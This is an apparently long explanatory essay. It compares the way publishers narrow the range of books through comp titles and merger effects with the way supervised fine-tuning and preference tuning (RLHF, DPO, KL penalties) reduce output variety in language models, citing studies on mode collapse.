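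Judge Florence Pan blocked the merger of Penguin Random House and Simon & Schuster because it would probably weaken competition for books that publishers expect to sell well. The government defined these as books with advances of at least $250,000. They make up 2% of the books that publishers acquire but 70% of their spending on advances. The Big Five buy 91% of them, and the merged company would have bought 49%. The government's economist estimated that advances would fall by about 4% for Penguin Random House's authors and 11.5% for Simon & Schuster's. Simon & Schuster's owner called off the sale three weeks after the decision, according to Law360's *UNITED STATES OF AMERICA v. BERTELSMANN SE & CO. KGAA et al*.

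Pan did not find that mergers had narrowed the range of books. The two companies accepted that if advances fell significantly, some authors would be unable to write, leaving fewer books and less variety. They denied that advances would fall, and Pan disagreed. Nobody measured how much the merger would reduce variety. She found the evidence inconclusive even on the simpler question of whether the 2013 merger of Penguin and Random House had lowered advances. So the ruling is good evidence that mergers weaken authors' bargaining position, but only indirect evidence that they reduce variety.

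The companies also argued that publishers can't tell in advance which books will be bestsellers, apart from those by celebrities and other established names. This is close to Goldman's view of Hollywood. Pan rejected the companies' argument, partly because several editors often compete for the same book and partly because books with high advances tend to sell well.

The second reason is only a correlation. Publishers spend several times as much on marketing the books they paid most for, so those books might sell well because editors recognised their appeal, because of the marketing, or both. To separate the two, a publisher would have to spend some of its marketing money on books chosen at random.

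### Whose books, and whose precedents

If comps favour books that resemble earlier successes, they may also favour authors who resemble earlier successful authors. McGrath tested this in "Comping White", an article for the Los Angeles Review of Books. She collected data on 10,220 new fiction releases from publishers' seasonal catalogues for 2013 to 2019, according to the blog post *Why Most Fiction Constitutes a Bunch of "Me Too" Books* (2019). White authors wrote more than 95% of the 500 most frequently used comps, according to Sinykin and Richard Jean So's *Has the DEI Backlash Come for Publishing?* (The Atlantic, 2024), which appears to describe the same study. McGrath concluded that writers of colour could either "beat the odds, or comp white" (quoted in Poets & Writers' *The Discrimination of Comp Titles, Reading Sacred Texts Today, and More*, 2019).

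For a New York Times analysis in 2020, So and Gus Wezerek counted the authors themselves. They used a worldwide library catalogue to list English-language fiction that prominent publishers released between 1950 and 2018. According to extracts in BookBrowse (2020), they kept only titles that had a digital edition and were held by at least ten libraries. This left 8,004 books by 4,010 authors, and they identified the author's race for 7,124 of the books.

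So's book *Redlining Culture* looks more closely at Random House in the second half of the twentieth century, and The Spectator's *Tallying race in post-war American fiction* reports the book's main counts. For the Atlantic article, Sinykin and So then extended the 2020 analysis to 1,730 more novels from four of the Big Five publishers. Two researchers independently checked each author's biographies, interviews and social media posts.

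| What the researchers counted | Period | Share by white authors |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction from prominent publishers | 1950–2018 | 95% |
| The same, final year only | 2018 | 89% |
| Random House books | 1950–2000 | 97% |
| Bestsellers | 1950–2000 | 98% |
| The 500 most used comps | 2013–2019 | more than 95% |
| Novels from four of the Big Five | 2019 | 88% |
| The same | 2023 | 75% |

For comparison, non-Hispanic white people made up 60% of the US population when So and Wezerek published. Writers of colour wrote 11% of the new books in their 2018 sample but fewer than 5% of the most used comps. But the samples differ, and comps come from earlier years' successes, an even larger share of which were by white writers. So comps might have passed on an imbalance in sales without adding to it.

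The imbalance in these counts was already severe in 1950, long before BookScan and most of the mergers, and it had eased somewhat by 2018. So the counts don't show that publishing became narrower as it came to rely more on data. Comps may have slowed the improvement, but nobody has compared publishers that used them heavily with similar publishers that didn't.

The white share then fell by 13 points in four years. *Study Finds Uptick in Publishing Diversity* (Somers, 2024) reports that Black authors' share rose from 4% to 9% and non-white authors' share from 9% to 16%. The second group seems to exclude Black authors, since the two shares add up to about the total in the Atlantic. Publishers used comps and BookScan throughout, but according to the literary agent Soumeya Bendimerad Roberts, editors became eager to buy books by these authors after the protests of summer 2020. Publishers can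 evidently ignore forecasts when they want to.

An author's race doesn't measure what is in the book, but there are signs that the contents broadened too. In recent decades, publishers had mostly accepted historical novels, family sagas, romances and satires from Black writers. Sinykin and So name Black authors who have since published horror, thrillers, fantasy and campus novels, but give no counts by genre.

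Resemblance to an earlier book doesn't always help, either. Amber Oliver, a former editor at Harper, told Sinykin and So that she had tried to buy books by writers of colour and had found comps for them. Colleagues still objected that there was "already a book out there like this", which is normally what a comp is meant to show. If her account is typical, prejudice also determined whether similarity counted for or against a book.

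The recent gains may not last. Early sales of the new books were disappointing, and some publishers concluded that the market was saturated. The agent Regina Brooks blamed publishers, who in her view lacked the internal structure to sell them. BookScan undercounts Black readers, many of whom buy from places it doesn't cover. Editors then use these sales figures to forecast sales of similar books. PEN America, the writers' organisation, warns that forecasts based on earlier books by authors of colour entrench inequities, because publishers probably didn't support those books well enough.

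### Books that came from outside

Authors can also publish outside the Big Five. Smaller publishers buy 58% of the books with advances below $50,000, but only 17% of those with advances above that. They take risks on new writers, and the large houses treat them as a "farm team", signing the writers who succeed. Ladee Hubbard, for example, published her first book with Melville House and her second with HarperCollins. Smaller publishers therefore widen the range of books in print, though perhaps not the range that bookshops display. Open Letter's post suggests that a sensible bookshop would give only 15–20% of its space to small presses' stranger titles.

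Self-publishing lets authors release books without a publisher's approval. Pan called it insignificant, because authors can't pay themselves an advance and their books rarely appear in print. She treated Colleen Hoover's success and the $40 million that Brandon Sanderson raised on Kickstarter as exceptions. But Pan was asking whether self-publishing gives an author with a $250,000 offer a realistic alternative. Even if it doesn't, it could still bring readers many books that publishers would have rejected.

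In *Storming the Gatekeepers* (2015), Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel found that books that were originally self-published had taken a growing share of places on bestseller lists, especially in romance. This fits Waldfogel's argument about music and film, and it is strong evidence that publishers had been turning away books, or whole kinds of book, that many people wanted. It is weaker evidence about variety, because many self-published romances could follow the same plot.

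Some kinds of fiction developed online before publishers would accept them. *Fifty Shades of Grey*, one of the books that McIntosh credited with most of her company's profit, began as fan fiction about the vampire series *Twilight*. LitRPG, in which characters gain levels and statistics as in a video game, grew on websites where authors post chapters as they write them. Matt Dinniman's *Dungeon Crawler Carl* started that way in 2020, and a Penguin Random House imprint took on the print edition four years later. By then the book had readers and sales, so an editor no longer had to guess whether such a book could sell.

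### The missing precedent

The lighthouse logbook novel has no such history. Its editor may like it and may not want to keep unusual books off the list. But the closest comparable title sold 3,000 copies, so the publisher forecasts 3,000 sales, offers a small advance and sets an even smaller marketing budget. Shops order one or two copies each. If the novel then sells 3,000, the forecast looks accurate, and the next editor with an experimental novel has another comparable title that sold 3,000.

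Each person in this chain has made a reasonable decision with the figures available. The forecasts may even be right on average, as Pan thought they broadly were. Yet publishers earn most of their profit from the few books that far outsell their forecasts, so excessive caution can reduce their profits as well as the variety of books available to readers. They have little chance of noticing, because a rejected book that would have found 100,000 readers has no sales figures unless someone else publishes it, whereas the loss from overpaying for an imitation appears in the publisher's accounts.

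## How does training on preferences remove variety from a model?

A publisher has to accept or reject the lighthouse logbook, but a model can vary what it writes. It could write the logbook in three stories out of ten and the daughter's rescue in the other seven, matching the split among the raters in the earlier example. But preference tuning normally trains the model to write the rescue much more often than that.

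Training shifts probability towards the daughter's story until the KL penalty cancels its 0.85-point lead. With β at 0.1, this happens when the story's probability relative to the logbook's has risen nearly 5,000-fold (0.1 × ln 5,000 is about 0.85). A model that used to write the two equally often would now write the logbook about once in 5,000 requests.

The same reasoning gives a formula for any two answers:

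*final odds = starting odds × e^(score gap / β)*

The odds here are one answer's probability divided by the other's. DPO has the same target. The formula describes training run perfectly to completion, which real training only approximates, but most theoretical explanations of lost variety start from it. They differ mainly in the cause they give for the score gap.

### A majority becomes a near-certainty

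The simplest source of a gap is raters who want different things, which is the case that Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) analysed in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. If a share *p* of raters prefers one answer, the reward model's score gap is the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). Putting that into the formula raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β. When both answers start out equally likely, the tuned model's odds are therefore:

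*(p/(1−p))^(1/β)*

Suppose 80% of raters prefer one answer, which is odds of 4 to 1. Training raises these odds to the power 1/β. A β of 1 therefore keeps the 80/20 split, while a β of 0.1 gives the model odds of 4 to the power 10, or about a million to one. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is usually between 10 and 100.

| β | Model's share if 51% of raters prefer the answer | If 70% do | If 80% do |
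|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 70% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 84% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 99.98% | 99.9999% |
| 0.01 | 98% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Training preserves more variety when raters' preferences are weak than when they are strong. Slocum and colleagues suggest that even if a rater barely prefers one of two synonyms, the tuned model will nearly always pick the same one. Their formula supports this only when β is at the low end of its range. When β is 0.1, a 51/49 preference becomes a 60/40 split, and an exact tie leaves the starting model's split unchanged.

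The effect extends beyond taste to problem-solving. In another of their examples, 60% of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates. At a β of 0.1, the model would try constructions 98% of the time. It could fail repeatedly on a problem that can only be solved with coordinates, while a more varied model would eventually try them.

Amplifying the majority is useful when the minority is mistaken. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the dataset that Slocum and colleagues trained on, and much of that disagreement is probably error. If three raters in ten misread a question, a model that nearly always sides with the other seven is better than one that reproduces the mistake 30% of the time. But the formula treats a mistaken minority and a minority with different taste the same way, because the reward model receives the same 70/30 split in both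 cases.

A tuned model also inherits the starting model's leanings, even when β is 1 and the reward model is perfect, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. Suppose the starting model writes the daughter's story 90% of the time, and 70% of raters prefer the logbook. At a β of 1, the odds of the daughter's story become 9 × 3/7, or about 3.9 to 1, so the model still writes it 79% of the time. At a β of 0.1, the model hardly ever writes the daughter's story. A β of about 0.28 would reproduce the raters' split for this pair of stories, but other pairs would need other values, and developers normally set one β for everything.

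Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the model practically ignores the minority's preference. A low β can cause this. They calculate that when β is 0.1, an answer that more than 70% of raters prefer gets over 99% of the probability. Collapse can also happen because the starting model almost never gives one of the answers, since tuning multiplies the starting probabilities and can't raise a probability of zero.

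To see how lopsided starting models are, they had two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, write pairs of answers to the same requests. In many pairs, the starting model assigned one answer a vastly higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that differences in length explain this. A text's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, so a long answer is far less likely than a short one. The test is therefore a poor guide to variety in the ordinary sense, because a model can tell stories with the same plot all the time even though any particular 500-word version is extremely improbable.

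All these figures also assume that the reward model's scores are on the right scale. Xiao and colleagues point out that dividing by β only rescales the scores. If a reward model understates how strongly raters agree, a β below 1 partly corrects the error, and the true amplification is smaller than the table shows.

### Raters prefer the familiar

Majority amplification requires a majority preference, but training can also remove variety when raters consider several stories equally good, because they may still choose the one that feels most familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that this typicality bias is a basic cause of mode collapse. They draw on a long line of psychological research which finds that people tend to like what they have met before and to judge text that is easy to read as truer and better.

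A base model offers a convenient measure of familiarity, since it has learned which texts are common. Zhang and colleagues therefore write the reward as:

*reward = true quality + α × ln(starting probability) + noise*

Here α is the strength of raters' bias towards commonplace answers. If α is zero, they judge only quality. With this reward, the formula for the tuned model raises each answer's starting share to the power 1 + α/β, then adjusts it for quality. When α is positive, the model's existing favourite among equally good answers therefore gains share from the others.

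To test for the bias, the researchers used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with the same correctness rating. Within these pairs, the answer to which a base model gave a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07 either way, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

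With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the exponent is 6.7. Imagine three equally good stories that a model writes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time before tuning:

| Story | Share before tuning | Share after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter relights the lamp | 50% | 97% |
| Keeper rescues a smuggler | 30% | 3% |
| Maintenance log | 20% | 0.2% |

This is an illustration, not a measurement, and it is less trustworthy for stories because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token (a token is a word or part of one), whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. The two are the same for one-token answers, such as a colour or a digit. For a story of 300 tokens, the equivalent α is 300 times smaller, so the exponent at a β of 0.1 falls from 6.7 to about 1.02, which would barely change the shares. The mechanism may well be real for long texts, but these numbers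 don't show that its effect there is strong.

The HelpSteer result is good evidence that raters favour predictable text, but weaker evidence that this preference is a bias. When two answers are equally correct, the more predictable one may also be clearer or better organised, and raters would then be right to find it more helpful.

Even so, typicality bias explains how a model could narrow when nobody objects to any of the alternatives, which majority amplification can't explain. It also works like a comp title. Just as editors forecast more success for a novel that resembles earlier successes, raters with typicality bias give a higher score to an answer that resembles a lot of earlier text.

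### Collapse as the correct solution

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that when a tuned model repeats itself, training has often worked as intended. Under common settings, the distribution of answers that earns the highest total, reward minus penalty, is concentrated on one answer or a few. Better data, more computing power or a better optimiser would bring the model closer to that distribution.

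Two answers may start out equally likely and have rewards that differ by 0.1. If β is 0.1, training makes the higher-scoring answer 2.7 times as likely as the other, and both remain in regular use. If β is 0.01, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely. If β is 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the factor has more than forty digits. A reward model can easily be wrong by 0.1, so a model trained with such a low β may drop an answer because of a scoring error.

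If two answers have exactly equal rewards, the score gap between them is zero, so the tuned model keeps their starting ratio whatever β is. An answer that was nine times rarer than an equally good alternative stays nine times rarer, even if lowering β lets the model move further from its starting point.

In the remaining case, the rarer answer is also the better one. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a pair in which the common answer had a reward of 0.75 and an answer almost seven times rarer had a reward of 1. After training, the two are equally likely when β is about 0.13, and the better answer becomes more likely than the common one as β falls below that. The model still produces both when β is near 0.13, but at a β of 0.01 the better answer would be about ten billion times likelier. At values above 0.13, the common answer remains the more likely one.

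Training can remove variety even when no humans rate the outputs. A program that marks mathematics problems, for example, gives every correct solution a reward of 1, and training on those rewards usually has the same form as training on human preferences.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce either 1 or 2 at random. Both answers earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned nothing. Since the rewards were equal, the formula predicts that the model would keep its starting ratio of 1s to 2s. Instead, across a range of β values, the model ended up producing only 1s or only 2s in every run but one. In most runs it produced only 1s, which it had favoured from the start.

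*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) proposes that variety is lost because reinforcement learning strengthens an answer in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average, multiplied by how often the model already gives it. Suppose a model answers "1" 60% of the time, "2" 30% of the time and nonsense 10% of the time, and that both numbers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while nonsense earns 0. The average reward is 0.9, so both correct answers beat it by 0.1. But the update for "1" is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, while the update for "2" is only 0.03. The model therefore comes to favour "1" even more, although it is no better than "2", and the larger share of "1" then strengthens its next update.

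Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable, and in one of their tests, on a simple grid with four equally rewarded regions, a standard training method put most of the probability on one region. But their proof covers training for reward alone, so collapse isn't inevitable in ordinary preference tuning, where a KL penalty pulls the model back towards its starting ratio. The push towards one answer also weakens as wrong answers disappear, because neither correct answer then scores much above the average. With a low β, however, the penalty is weak, and chance differences in which answers the model tries could still tip it towards one of them. This seems the most likely explanation for the runs that got stuck on 1.

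Researchers also disagree about whether the form of the penalty matters. The usual KL penalty averages over the tuned model's answers, so it ignores any answer the model no longer gives. Dropping one of two equally likely answers adds a penalty of only 0.69 × β. The opposite version averages over the starting model's answers, so dropping one completely would make the penalty infinite. Many researchers have therefore blamed the usual version for lost variety. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that the field has neglected the alternatives, but GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the strength of the penalty, the rewards and how likely the starting model was to give each answer matter more than which model's answers the penalty averages over.

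They are right about equally good answers, since both versions of the penalty keep those answers in their starting ratio. For unequal answers, their own formulas suggest that the penalty's direction matters a good deal. In the lighthouse example, with β at 0.1, the opposite penalty would leave the logbook with about 5.5% of the answers instead of 0.02%. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the usual penalty causes collapse when a model isn't flexible enough to match its target exactly, which an analysis of perfect solutions doesn't cover. A model that can only approximate a target with two peaks will tend to cover only one of them.

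### What happens when raters disagree

The calculations so far compare two answers at a time. With three or more answers, the reward model also has to combine the comparisons into one ranking, and the top-ranked answer may not be the one that most people like best.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a standard reward model ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting method that scores each answer by how often voters prefer it to each of the alternatives. An answer therefore earns points for being a voter's second choice, but none for being their last.

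Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with five voters and three colours. Two voters rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Counting every pairwise comparison gives:

| Colour | Wins against the other two colours | Borda score | Voters who put it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 5 against green, 2 against blue | 7 | 2 |
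| Blue | 3 against red, 3 against green | 6 | 3 |
| Green | 2 against blue, 0 against red | 2 | 0 |

Three of the five voters rank blue first, so it would beat either rival in a straight vote. But red wins the Borda count, because two voters rank blue last and nobody ranks red last. Without green, which nobody ranked first, blue would have won 3 to 2.

Pooling the votes makes red, the compromise, the winner, and a low β then magnifies its lead. Fitting the standard reward formula to these fifteen votes gives red a reward only about 0.3 points higher than blue's. But if all three colours start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the tuned model outputs red about 95% of the time, blue about 5% and green almost never.

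Borda counting also ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants, most of whom come from well-off families and don't want to read about the Pell Grant, a US government grant for students from poor families. Suppose the information is worth −1 point to the 80% of users who find it a slight nuisance and 20 points to each of the others. It is worth 3.2 points per student on average, but it loses the vote by 80 to 20. Intensity didn't matter to the television advertiser in Steiner's model either, since a devoted viewer was worth no more than an indifferent one. However, Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that counting intensity could be dangerous, because it would give the most weight to whoever had the most extreme views.

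In art, the Borda count favours work that few people dislike over work that some people love and others can't stand. The logbook novel is probably in the second group. But this applies only under certain conditions, and researchers have identified several exceptions:

- The original proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair of answers equally likely to come up for comparison. Raters in practice see a small and uneven selection.
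- It also assumes a reward model that can assign any score to any answer. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a simple linear reward model can't reproduce the Borda ranking.
- *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF does respect majorities when only one person judges each pair.
- If everyone's choices fit a single scale of scores, the Borda winner and the head-to-head winner are the same answer, as *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows.

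The five voters' choices don't fit a single scale. Blue beats red, and red beats green 5 to 0, so on a single scale blue should beat green easily, but it wins only 3 to 2. Choices about stories and pictures may often fail to fit a single scale too, because people judge them by different standards, but none of these papers measures how often.

Sometimes no answer is the overall favourite. In another of Maura-Rivero and colleagues' examples, Ana prefers red to blue to green, Bob prefers green to red to blue, and Carla prefers blue to green to red. Each colour gets three points, so the obvious policy would be to name each a third of the time. But random variation in training will probably give one colour a slightly higher score, and a low β can then make the model name that colour much more often than the others.

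### How far a model resembles a studio

Preference tuning, like the hit-driven industries, rewards whatever pleases an average audience and gives no credit for pleasing people whom existing work leaves out. RLHF normally scores each answer by itself, so the thousandth story about a lighthouse keeper's daughter earns the same reward as the first. Similarly, the second and third channels in Steiner's model did better by showing type A again than by showing type B.

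A studio spending $100 million has to choose one script, while a model can write the logbook for one person and the daughter's story for the next for a few cents each. A company whose chatbot answers hundreds of millions of people is also more like Steiner's single owner than one of his competing channels. In his model, that owner had a reason to offer all three types of programme.

Variety still lowers approval when the model doesn't know who is asking. If 70% of users prefer the daughter's story and everyone gets it, 70% of them get their favourite. If the model mixes the two stories 70/30 at random, only 58% do (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). So when each user asks for one story, always giving the majority's favourite is the best policy, and the training objective is working as its designers intended. That policy is no longer best when someone asks for two stories, because one of each would include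 everybody's favourite, while two about the daughter would still please only 70%.

During RLHF, a single reward model typically scores every answer, so an answer that gets a low score has no second judge, whereas a manuscript rejected by one editor can be sent to another.

### Where real training departs from the formulas

No tuned model is likely to match these calculations exactly, most obviously because developers stop training early. The formula describes a model whose training has run to completion, and a model stopped before then keeps more of its original spread. Xiao and colleagues infer from public information that OpenAI has used early stopping. They add that it reduces the bias without removing it, because training still moves the model toward the same result. Maura-Rivero and colleagues likewise say that near-certainty requires a negligible penalty, which could come from very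 long training or a very small β.

β can also change during training. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first researchers to apply RLHF to language models set a target distance between the tuned model and its starting point, and software adjusted β by up to 2% at each step to maintain it. Such a target preserves variety only if it is small, because going from two equally likely answers to one moves the model a distance of only 0.69.

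Imperfect optimisation can also preserve or destroy variety. If a model hasn't fully learned its reward, it will keep some answers that the formula would have removed. But a model may also lose one of two equally good answers because it happened to try the other more often, as in the experiment with 1s and 2s.

Training data can narrow a model before raters see any answers. Zhang and colleagues list supervised fine-tuning and the rigid templates that developers use to format conversations as other causes of lost variety. In standard RLHF, preference training starts from the fine-tuned model, which also writes the answers that raters compare. Raters therefore can't choose a kind of answer that this model never produces, such as a logbook.

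These departures are so large that we can't use the formulas to calculate how much variety a real model has lost. In one test by GX-Chen and colleagues, a small chat model gave an average of 4.01 distinct kinds of answer before ordinary reinforcement learning on a reward model's scores and 3.96 after it, a drop well within the margin of error.

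## How much variety do models lose, and which stage of training removes it?

Measuring what training does to a real model requires checkpoints, the copies that developers save after each stage. Robert Kirk and colleagues made one of the first careful comparisons of checkpoints in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). On summaries, RLHF made a model's answers more alike, both to the same request and across different requests. On general instructions, it made no meaningful difference, according to the summary of the study in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026).

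Most companies release only the finished model, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison on well-known chatbots. The best evidence therefore comes from a few open projects, especially Olmo, a family of models for which the non-profit Allen Institute for AI publishes checkpoints and training data.

### Three routes from one base model

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) gives the fullest account. The researchers tested 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, all of the same modest size, on 15 tasks that ranged from summaries and mathematics to short stories. Each checkpoint wrote 16 answers to every prompt, and the researchers used text embeddings to measure how much the answers differed in meaning.

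The checkpoints come from three training routes that start from the same base model. The Think route begins with supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million reasoned answers written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct route begins with supervised fine-tuning on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Both then go through DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. RL-Zero skips supervised fine-tuning and DPO and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks.

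| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7% | 93% |

Think and Instruct end up with nearly the same amount of variety, but preference tuning seems to remove little from Think and much more from Instruct, probably because Think had little left to lose by then. The loss at each stage depends on how much variety the earlier stages left, so it is hard to tell from any table of this kind which stage is responsible.

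Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's sharp loss of variety to its narrow fine-tuning data, since two teachers write in fewer ways than many do. But the Instruct route started from the Think checkpoint, after the 62% drop, rather than from the base model. Further training on the broader data then restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. The experiment therefore shows that broader data can partly repair a narrow model, but not how much variety a base model would lose if it were trained only on the broader data.

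RL-Zero shows that reinforcement learning doesn't have to remove much variety. This is consistent with the formulas in the last section, even though the training had no KL penalty, because those formulas assume completed training and the RL-Zero models had changed much less than the others. They solved 50–61% of a set of school mathematics problems, against 93% for Think. Their rewards also came mostly from mathematics, code and explicit instructions, so their results are weak evidence of what rewarding human approval would do to a base model.

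The trade-off between variety and quality was clearest in stories. The base model's 16 stories amounted to 6.9 effectively different ones by the Vendi score, compared with about 2.6 for the finished Think and Instruct models. An AI judge, GPT-4.1 mini, preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. RL-Zero kept practically all the variety but won only about half of its comparisons. No model in the experiment wrote stories that were both varied and good. Like the rater in the first section, the judge compared only two stories at a time, so it could not penalise repetition across the set.

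A reader might not notice the repetition, because the tuned model, Think, tells similar stories in different words. A score for the variety of words and phrases in its stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning between them fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Some of the lost variety was worthless. A base model asked for a sum will give many different answers, most of them wrong. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated the loss of wrong answers from the loss of variety among correct ones by looking only at correct answers. Narrowing among correct answers made up less than 10% of the lost variety on one set of programming problems and 38% on another. It made up 57–64% in mathematics and 83% on instructions with explicit format rules. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, 2024) adds that tuned models tend to write longer answers that combine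 points the base model would have spread over several, so each answer contains more variety even though the answers resemble one another. This is a good defence of tuned models on factual questions, but it works less well for stories, because merging three plots produces a different story.

### One-word answers

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, used a much simpler test. He gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each, and asked for a single word. Each prompt had hundreds of acceptable answers, and he compared the models' responses by exact matching.

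"Oak" made up 95% of the trees named, "hammer" 95% of the tools and "rose" 92% of the flowers. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single word accounted for at least 80% of the answers. The prompt "Pick a word" allowed any word, and 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Answers from the 87 models from the major labs were slightly more concentrated than those from the full group, so small or eccentric models didn't cause this. When Parikh dropped the instruction to give one word, "oak" still led with about the same share, so that instruction didn't cause it either.

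For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models with American students surveyed in about 2004. The students had listed as many examples as they could, and he used the first one each student wrote. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. Only 31% of students listed oak as their first tree. Orange was the first fruit for 14% of students, but it came up in 3 of 828 model answers.

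One of the two exceptions was marginal. The other was countries, where 66% of the students named their own, the United States, while the models' answers were spread across Japan, France, Canada and other countries.

The comparison with the survey is imperfect because students making a long list may start differently from someone who gives a single answer, and the students were surveyed two decades before the models. Pooling eight answers from each model also mixes agreement between models with each model's repetition of itself. So Parikh gave each model one vote, for its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories where he had the full human results. The top answer took 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the people's. The effective number of different answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. These gaps are so large that the flaws in the comparison probably don't matter much.

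How common a word is in the training text mostly doesn't explain why models favour it. "Potato" is more common than "carrot" in written English, yet it made up 4 of 828 answers to "Name a vegetable", while "carrot" made up 92%. If models had picked among their own answers in proportion to how common the words are, the leading answer would have averaged 12% of the total, but it averaged 63%.

### Imitation or approval?

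Parikh also ran the prompts on open checkpoints to see when in training the popular answers become dominant. Two other studies measured each stage with quite different tests. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to answer in stated proportions, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%, and measured the error on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o, given that instruction 200 times, answered A every time. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, asked factual questions ten times each and counted how often all ten answers were essentially the same. In every row below, a higher number means less variety.

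| Measure and model | Base | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of one-word answers that match the most popular one, Olmo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| The same, Olmo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| The same, Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |
| Error in matching stated proportions, Olmo 2 | 0.236 | 0.321 | 0.411 | 0.442 |
| Questions with ten matching answers, Zephyr | 0% | 1.5% | 4.0% | no such stage |

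Supervised fine-tuning causes the largest loss of variety in all three of Parikh's rows, and in Tülu 3 the later stages restore a little of it. Part of that loss comes from the model learning to answer the question, since a base model may respond to "Name a tree" with something that isn't a tree. In Olmo 2, DPO added about as much error as fine-tuning did. In Zephyr it added more, and Liu concludes that DPO causes the collapse.

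Liu's paper makes the firmest claim that preference tuning is to blame, but its evidence is the weakest. The change affects 4% of questions, and these are factual questions, where users often want agreement. The same test on Tülu 3 found almost no effect, at 0.5%. The paper also reports a much larger rise in Qwen3-14B, from 1% to 28.5%, but this compares the base model with the finished one, so it can't show which stage was responsible.

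Studies of story writing don't establish which stage removes the most variety. *Mind the Gap* (2025) measured how closely a model's output as a whole matches a reference collection, and found a steep drop at DPO in two generations of Olmo. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) estimated how many ways a text could plausibly continue, and found that fine-tuning caused the largest drop in another open pipeline. DPO and the older kind of RLHF then reduced variety further, by similar amounts. On general prompts, *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found a significant fall in variety at every stage of Olmo 2.

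Preference tuning also doesn't always narrow a model that has already been through the earlier stages. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) describes 1,000 steps of DPO on a finished Llama model with β at 0.01. The reward rose, and the number of meaningfully different answers didn't collapse. According to the formulas, a β this low should eventually cause a severe loss of variety. Perhaps 1,000 steps was too few or, as with Think, there wasn't much variety left to remove.

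In these results, imitation removes more variety than any other stage in most open pipelines. Preference tuning removes more, but how much depends heavily on the recipe. So if "training for approval" means preference tuning alone, it probably isn't the main reason these models are narrow. We don't know whether that is also true of the most popular chatbots, because their developers may tune much harder on preferences than the open projects do, and nobody outside those companies has the checkpoints.

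### What imitation brings out

The evidence suggests that fine-tuning narrows a model's output by making it give its already common answers more often, rather than by making different answers common.

Parikh took about six leading answers in each category and checked which one the base models gave the highest probability. It was the most popular answer in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Fine-tuning didn't raise that share, but in the largest model it shifted more of the probability onto the top answer.

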